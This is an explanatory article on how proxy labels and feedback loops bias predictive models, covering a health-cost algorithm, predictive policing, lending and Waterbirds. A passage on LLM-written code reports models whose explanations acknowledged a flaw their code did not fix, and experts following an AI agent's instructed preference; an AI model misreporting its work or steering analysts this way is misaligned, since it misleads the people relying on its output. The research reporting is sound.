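Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how this gap affected selection by simulating a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illness recorded after the algorithm made its predictions, so no real model could be expected to match it.

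Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2, and the algorithm did not select enough of them to make up for the difference. A simple comparison of selection rates would have missed this problem. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm chose them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor checking for demographic parity might have concluded that it favoured them.

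### Accurate for cost, wrong for need

The algorithm predicted cost well, which was the task its developers had set. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost in both groups, but not for illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model because it was calibrated for cost.

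An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in white patients and $1,500 in Black patients, and a model predicts everyone's cost exactly.

| Invented patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient 1 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Black patient 1 | 5 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| White patient 2 | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
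| Black patient 2 | 4 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the programme has one place, a white patient with four conditions gets it ahead of a Black patient with five. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both score $6,000. Yet the model predicts every patient's cost correctly, so a given score means the same cost in both groups.

Suppose the developer adds ten more Black patients like these, or gives each Black patient ten times the weight. The model's error on every patient is still zero, so the weighted average is also zero and training changes nothing. Real predictions are less exact, and more data would improve them for Black patients, but only as estimates of cost, which is lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. The recorded costs are accurate, unlike randomly flipped labels. A developer could try to raise Black patients' scores by giving extra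 weight only to the expensive ones, but would first need to know how far cost understates their illness.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 1,024 patients, split equally between two races. They estimated how many records a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group. Among patients with high total costs, the estimates for the two races differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests that the high-cost label covered different kinds of patient in each group. When they defined high risk by chronic conditions instead, they found no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, because the method compares how hard the records are to learn rather than how ill the patients are, but it is consistent with the argument that balancing a sample cannot correct a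 wrong label.

Giving the model more information about each patient can even make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare a model that predicts a proxy outcome from features $X$ with one that also uses an extra feature $Z$. If $Y$ is the true outcome, such as need, their theorem can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_{X}-Y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}\mid X)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)].$$

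The left-hand side is the change in error on the true outcome when the developer adds $Z$. The first term on the right measures how much $Z$ changes the predictions, and it is never negative. The last term measures whether those changes follow the true outcome, and if they move opposite to it, the error must rise.

Suppose two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives much further from a hospital. That patient makes fewer visits, so greater distance predicts lower costs. But someone who received the same diagnoses in fewer visits may well be sicker. Including distance would then improve the cost predictions but worsen the estimates of need, and a test on cost data would show only the improvement.

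### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table uses records held back from training to describe the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

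| Model trained on | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Predicting avoidable cost gave a share in between, probably because Black patients made more emergency visits, which this label counts. Obermeyer and colleagues say the three models predicted about equally well, but an insurer might disagree, because switching from total cost to chronic conditions cut the top group's share of spending by about a quarter. Cost was a reasonable target for a programme meant partly to save money, and an actuarial review of ten leading algorithms had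 judged them by how well they predicted it.

Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

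A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Optum and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used existing records, so it doesn't show how patients fared afterwards.

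### Illness also has to be recorded

The excess that fell by 84% includes only recorded conditions, and a condition is usually recorded only after a patient has seen a doctor. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the recorded one of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank them too low. Laboratory results are only a partial check, because doctors normally decide who gets tested.

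UK Biobank, a large British research project, avoided that problem by testing every participant's blood at enrolment. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They also trained models to each choose which 10% of the people without a recorded diagnosis should be tested. All the models used the same inputs, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results.

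| Condition suggested by blood test | No record at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases missed by learning from diagnoses instead of blood results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

The last column shows the shortfall relative to the number of cases found by the models trained on blood results. Those models needed 11 tests to find each case of anaemia, compared with 15 for models trained on diagnoses and 33 for random testing. A single abnormal result is not enough for a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline one. But the shortfall for diabetes and anaemia was larger when Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe results.

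In UK Biobank, diagnosis records were sometimes more complete for disadvantaged groups. Among participants with blood results in the anaemia range, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of the condition, compared with 36% of white participants, and the most deprived had one more often than the least deprived. US records may differ, because UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average and Britain has a public health service. Still, a developer cannot assume that diagnoses always understate illness in disadvantaged groups.

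For diabetes, learning from diagnoses did disadvantage non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the non-white people with unrecorded high blood sugar, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. But to do so, the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range. The blood test may also give higher results for South Asian and Black people than for white people with the same blood sugar levels, so even a laboratory measurement can be a biased proxy.

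Testing models against later diagnoses does not solve the problem either, because it can lead a developer to choose a model that is poor at detecting illness. Of four models for anaemia, the one that best predicted who would be diagnosed within five years was the worst at identifying who had low haemoglobin at enrolment.

Jeong and colleagues recovered part of the shortfall by adding people with abnormal blood results to the recorded cases. Where such tests do not exist, researchers can try to model the gaps in the records. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) does this for kidney disease by treating the true state of the disease as hidden and modelling how testing and diagnosis differ between patients. These methods rely on assumptions about how doctors test and record illness, and the records alone may not be enough to check those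 assumptions.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients will benefit most from a care programme, and ideally those are the patients it should select. Health systems assume that they are the people with the greatest need. That may often be true, but a patient with an advanced disease could gain less from a nurse's calls than one whose diabetes has just begun to worsen.

### How developers choose targets now

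Soon after the 2019 findings, New York officials told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", although it had reproduced their results. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which draws on the researchers' later work, reports that they found poorly chosen labels far more often than unrepresentative training data. This finding covers only the algorithms they examined, so it may not hold across the industry.

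Some health systems now predict outcomes other than cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a care management model at UC Davis Health that predicts unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits. The health system had already chosen to predict these because it wanted to reduce them. An audit of 114,311 people found that the model's calibration differed between groups, with lower predicted probabilities for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients than for white patients. The audit compared predictions with recorded visits, so it could not show whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

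*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for models already trained on proxy outcomes. The auditor calibrates a model's score separately for each outcome, then checks whether it predicts its intended target better than it predicts a sensitive attribute such as race, as it should. A score that fails is suspect, but the auditor needs some data on the intended target to run the test.

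Analysts also increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, which can leave the choice of target to the model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave such tasks to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested for a related mistake rather than the use of proxies such as cost. Their healthcare task was to predict how patients would fare without extra care. Some patients in the records had received that care and may have done better because of it, so a prediction model trained on everyone could wrongly treat similar patients as low-risk. One solution is to train only on patients who did not receive the extra care, if the recorded features capture the relevant differences between the two groups.

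Without guidance, none of the six older models solved the healthcare task, and only 2% of the five newer models' responses did. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not deal with it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses across the tasks were correct. For the newer models, a plain description of how the decision affects the outcome was nearly always enough. An analyst who has not noticed the problem will not supply that description, and may not question the result. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

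## Police patrols and loans: decisions that produce the next training data

A care programme can change its patients' health, which changes the outcomes that a later model learns from. Patrols and loans affect the data more directly, because the decision determines whether anyone records an outcome. Officers discover offences where they patrol, and lenders learn about repayment only from people who received a loan. A system trained on such records can create a feedback loop, in which its decisions produce new records that seem to confirm its mistakes.

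### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, a US company, sold software that told police each day which small areas had the highest risk of crime. Its published algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The predicted rate in area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded incidents. Each incident raises the prediction by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and $\omega$, and the increase fades at rate $\omega$. An offence that nobody records has no effect.

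In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

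To study feedback, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and added the extra incidents to its data. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger difference between the targeted areas and the rest of the city.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that drug crime was a useful test because health surveys measure it independently. The feedback result doesn't depend on those surveys, because even representative records become unrepresentative if police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them. However, the 20% figure was an assumption.

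### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Police make 100 patrols a month. A patrol in either district finds an incident half the time, and nobody else reports crime.

If police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, 60 patrols find 30 incidents in North and 40 patrols find 20 in South. The new records are again split 60 to 40, so they seem to confirm the old ones. If police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, they record 50 new incidents a month in North and none in South.

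| Total records (North's share) | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| After one month | 90 and 60 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) |
| After six months | 240 and 160 (60%) | 360 and 40 (90%) |

In the last column, South disappears from the new data immediately. Its share stays above zero only because of its old records, which software that trains on recent months would eventually drop.

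The steady 60% is an average, and chance can move the split either way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the records as balls of two colours in an urn. Each day an officer draws a ball to choose a district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if they find a crime there. When crime rates are equal, North's share settles at a random value, so even unlimited patrols would not show that the districts are the same. That value follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(n_N, n_S)$, where $n_N$ and $n_S$ are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 starting records, the final share will usually be between 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4, there is about a one-in-four chance that South ends up with more records than North.

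Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the records eventually concentrate entirely in the second. By a rough calculation, if each district started with 50 records and police never deleted any, the second district's share would reach 90% only after more than a trillion incidents. The records concentrate faster when the districts differ more or when police delete old records sooner. In a simulation of two Oakland districts, with 1% of records deleted each day, nearly all patrols went to the busier district within 1,000 days, although it had only 57% of the crime.

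Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the urn model sends about 60% of patrols to that Oakland district, close to the correct 57%. But this result assumes that residents report the same share of crime everywhere. If people in North reported twice as many incidents as people in South, two thirds of patrols would end up in North despite the equal crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom called the police.

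### Weighting incidents by their chance of discovery

The standard correction, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each discovered incident by $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that police would discover it. If detection is equally likely on every patrol, each district's share of patrols can replace $p$. In the first month of proportional patrols, North's 30 incidents count as 30/0.6 = 50 and South's 20 as 20/0.4 = 50. The new data then show equal crime in the two districts and gradually outweigh the old records.

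Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards records instead. It keeps each of North's incidents with 40% probability and each of South's with 60% probability, which leaves an average of 12 in each district. Police could use this filter even with software they can't modify. In 300 simulated years of PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected patrol shares varied widely between runs. The corrected shares stayed around the right value but were still noisy.

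Police can use the correction only if they know the chance of a patrol in each place. They must also know which incidents patrols discovered, because incidents reported by residents should not get the same weights. As with any reweighting, the correction fails for a district that gets no patrols and is unstable for one that gets very few.

The correction also requires officers to be equally likely to detect and record an offence in both districts. Suppose the districts have equal crime, but officers in South ignore half the offences they would record in North. The corrected data will still show twice as much crime in North, and readers could not learn why from even a perfect log of patrols.

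### Evidence from real patrols

In the urn model, patrols find crime but do not prevent it. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested the effect of real patrols in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, police there added burglary to the crimes that PredPol predicted. Officers then received a new map, but the software kept producing the old one. Jabri compared the places the old map marked before the change, when officers could see it, with the places it marked afterwards, when they could not. Directing officers to a place reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 30%. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence for this was weak.

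Patrols can therefore lower an area's later crime predictions by preventing robberies, or raise them through traffic stops and drug searches, which create records wherever police go. Jabri also found that arrests of white people for serious violence fell in the targeted places, with no comparable fall for Black people.

In a Los Angeles trial, police in three divisions used either PredPol's algorithm or an analyst's map, chosen at random each day. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the two methods. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. The algorithm used records of burglaries and vehicle crimes, which mostly come from public reports, and Brantingham and colleagues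 caution that arrest data might give worse results. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because incidents from both kinds of day went into the same police records.

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler hot-spot maps in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, and both produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police numbers in five. The researchers conclude that its bias grew faster, but in most settings the racial gap changed fastest under a hot-spot map. In some settings, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods. Because the simulation uses recorded crime as its measure of true crime, it can't show how biased the records already were.

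The Markup (2021), working with Gizmodo, analysed predictions that PredPol had sent to police, which it noted the Oakland study had not done. Across 38 jurisdictions, the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. This confirms unequal targeting but doesn't show how much of it came from feedback rather than from differences in crime or reporting. Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020. The R Street Institute reports that only six of the 161 studies of such systems in a 2024 review met the review's strongest standard of evidence.

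### What a lender cannot see

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. The lender accepts 500 from group A and 200 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The table gives one possible outcome for A's rejected applicants and two for B's.

| | Group A | Group B, case 1 | Group B, case 2 |
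|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 450 | 180 | 180 |
| Accepted, defaulted | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 150 | 60 | 400 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 350 | 740 | 400 |
| Accuracy of all decisions | 80% | 92% | 58% |
| Share of repayers accepted | 75% | 75% | 31% |

Equal opportunity holds in case 1 and fails badly in case 2, but the lender sees only the top two rows of outcomes, which are the same in both cases. If the lender uses only accepted applicants, its decisions look 90% accurate for both groups. Its acceptance rate among known repayers is 100% for both, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that an equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero.

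Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that it accepted between 18% and 100% of the people in B who would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points to methods for calculating such bounds under stated assumptions about how the selection worked.

### Guessing the missing repayments

Lenders more often impute the missing outcomes, filling them in with predictions. They can seldom check the results, but the online lender Monedo could, because it had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. The rejected applicants were riskier on average, so a model tested only on accepted customers would look better than it is.

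Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to compare ways of training a model. The table shows the average share of bad loans if the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants whom each model ranks safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|
| Assume that all would have defaulted | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Ignore them, but reweight the accepted | 23.5% |
| Impute outcomes for a selected few | 22.1% |

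The last method did best partly because it left out many doubtful guesses, but the gain was modest. Imputation helped more with testing models than with training them. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly drew outcomes for the rejected applicants, using existing risk scores as probabilities, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Under their assumptions about loan terms, better testing was worth about $29 per loan and better training about $3.

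More accurate predictions overall can still be wrong for one group. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this distorts a comparison. Let $r$ be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and $\epsilon$ the predicted repayment rate among its rejected members minus the true rate. The measured gap in repayment ability between A and B is then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+r_A\epsilon_A-r_B\epsilon_B.$$

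Suppose that case 2 is true, but the model predicts that only 60 of B's 800 rejected applicants would have repaid, when 400 actually would have. For B, $r\epsilon$ is 0.8 × (60 − 400)/800 = −0.34. If the predictions for A are correct, B's measured repayment ability is 36 percentage points below A's, although the true gap is 2. The same error makes the lender look fair, because it appears to accept 75% of the repayers in both groups.

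### Accepting some applicants at random

Lending to some people who would normally be rejected replaces guesses about repayment with real outcomes. If the lender records each person's chance of acceptance, it can weight the results as in the patrol example. But about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, when about 770 would have if the borrowers had been like its usual customers. The lender loses money on bad loans and may recover it from other customers, while the borrowers can face debt collection and damaged credit records.

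Extra loans can help borrowers. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged 200% a year. A computer told loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom they had just rejected as marginal. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to report hunger at home, though their mental health seemed somewhat worse. The extra loans appeared profitable, but less so than ordinary ones.

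This experiment produced incomplete training data because it excluded people whom the loan officers considered clearly uncreditworthy. The officers also approved only 53% of the applicants the computer selected, probably those they trusted most, so the repayment records don't represent even the marginal group. The lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part in the decision.

Some lenders already make partly random decisions without planning to. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, by Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, examines a British lender that matched applicants with loan examiners almost at random. Lenient examiners accept some people whom strict ones would reject, so researchers can see how loans to borderline applicants perform. The lender was biased against immigrant and older applicants, judged by long-run profit. This method doesn't require lenders to approve applicants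 by lottery, but it provides no outcomes for people whom every examiner would refuse.

### A lending rule that keeps exploring

Valdrighi and colleagues build exploration into SELLF, an algorithm that learns a lending rule by trial and error. A second model predicts whether rejected applicants would have repaid. SELLF estimates that model's error on rejected applicants from those accepted under any earlier version of the rule, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. It then penalises a rule if the measured gap between groups exceeds half the permitted level, or if the accepted and rejected applicants become too different. Because the error estimate is unreliable for kinds of applicant SELLF has rarely accepted, the second penalty leads it to accept some riskier people.

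The fairness guarantee requires that everyone who might be rejected had some chance of acceptance under an earlier rule. Decisions must also depend only on recorded features and group membership, so a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch would violate this condition. The relationship between those features and repayment must stay the same over time.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF on simulated borrowers whose credit scores rose by one point when they repaid and fell by one when they defaulted. They allowed a gap in equal opportunity of up to 0.05 and gave the lender a starting balance of 1,000.

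| Method | True gap | Lender's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods using accepted applicants only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method given everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with some automatic rejections | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The three fairness methods in the second row did little better than profit-seeking because the gap they could measure was always zero. SELLF nearly eliminated the true gap (0.03, though the paper's text gives 0.05), but the lender's gain was about 60% smaller. Exploration can't explain all of that loss, since the method that already knew everyone's outcome earned even less. The version with automatic rejections still met the target, even though it broke the requirement that everyone have some chance of acceptance.

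In a simulation of bail decisions, SELLF reduced the gap in accuracy between groups to 0.05, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the methods given only some outcomes. In a simulation of school admissions, the gap in students' chances of passing an exam stayed at 0.12, no better than with full information.

SELLF trained for 500,000 steps in each simulation, where bad loans harmed nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that training on real applicants may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and suggest adapting the method to historical records. That would avoid new losses, but it could work only for the kinds of applicants the lender had sometimes accepted.

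## Waterbirds: training for the worst-off group

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs that researchers biased on purpose, so they know which images break the pattern. Unlike patrol and loan records, it isn't missing outcomes that a developer needs, and nearly all of its labels are correct. It is therefore a convenient test of whether a training method can stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

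In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and about 95% of landbirds appear in a forest.

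For each of the four groups, the table compares a rule that uses only the background with a network trained in the ordinary way (ERM). The network's accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share | Background rule | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
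| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |

The background rule uses no information about the bird, yet it is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The ordinary network uses some, but it still makes far more mistakes when the background is misleading. Its average accuracy is 97.3% on the training mixture and would be 85.4% if the four groups were the same size. ERM gives little weight to mistakes on misleading backgrounds, because getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

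### Minimising the worst group's loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the lowest error under the worst distribution in a stated set. If the set is too broad, the model prepares for situations that will never arise. Sagawa and colleagues use a narrower set, which contains every possible mixture of the four groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group has on its own, so their method, group DRO, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

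$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta,z_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The method needs every training image to be labeled with its group, but the finished model can classify new images without group labels.

The simplest algorithm would train on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but this can make training unstable. Group DRO instead gives each group a weight $q_g$ and alternates between two updates:

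$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\gamma\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The first update raises each group's weight exponentially with its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The second changes the model to reduce the weighted loss. The constants $\eta$ and $\gamma$ set the step sizes. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches of images.

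Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and $\eta$ is 1, which is larger than usual so that one update has a visible effect. The exponentials of the invented losses below add up to 8.11, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the new weights.

| Group | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight | Weight under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
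| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Waterbirds on land now account for about 61% of the weighted loss, compared with 8% under ERM. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the group's weight to 0.56. Once the model improves on these images, their weight falls relative to any group with a higher loss.

Fixed weights chosen in advance may not work as well as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that weights giving the same result exist when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. In tests on Waterbirds, weighting every group equally reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which models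 can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for recognising contradictions. Equal weights reached 64.8% there, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can classify every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero for all four groups, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct. But a network can fit those 56 images by memorising their details, which doesn't help it recognise other waterbirds on land.

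Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1. Another form stops training early, in this case after a single pass through the data.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
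|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Strong penalty with size adjustment | not tested | not tested | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Regularisation alone made ERM much less accurate on the smallest group. When a network can't fit every training example, ERM leaves the errors where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

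With the usual penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 17 points higher than ERM's. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which networks use gender as a shortcut for hair colour, both methods scored 41.1% with that penalty. The strong penalty raised group DRO to 86.7% and lowered ERM to 37.8%.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. To account for this gap, Sagawa and colleagues added a size adjustment, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore gives the small group more weight than its training loss alone would. A larger $C$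 helped the small groups further but hurt the large ones.

### Three simpler methods

The simplest alternative is to discard data until every group is the size of the smallest, as Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Ordinary training on those images reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in the same experiments, a difference within the variation between runs.

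Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. Without a penalty, a logistic regression that can separate the training data perfectly ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so giving some examples more weight doesn't move it, but removing examples can. Neural networks behaved similarly. Averaged over four benchmarks, weak regularisation lowered the worst-group accuracy of subsampling by 1.5 points and that of group DRO by 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a linear classifier of this kind when extreme examples are fairly common.

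But discarding data can remove information the model needs. On MultiNLI, subsampling reached 68.9%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest the gap arises because the shortcut in MultiNLI helps with only a small share of the sentences, so the model has to learn other features anyway and benefits from the extra examples.

Liu and colleagues train two networks. They stop the first one early, collect the training images it gets wrong, and repeat those images many times when training the second. The first network tends to learn the background before the birds, so its mistakes include many of the mismatched images. On Waterbirds, its mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set.

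This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Roughly half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are fairly rare in the data overall. Leaving those images out of the repeated set lowered the result to 80.7%, so finding images with the wrong background accounted for only part of the gain. Idrissi and colleagues found almost no benefit from error upweighting when they allowed each method 50 combinations of settings. It reached 85.6%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training.

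The method also relies on correct labels. When an image has the wrong label, the first network can classify it correctly and still be counted as mistaken. Repeating that image then trains the second network on the labeller's error.

The third method changes only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines them into a decision. A network that relies too much on the background may still have learned useful features of the birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed keeping the earlier layers and refitting the last one on held-out data balanced between groups. This method reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds.

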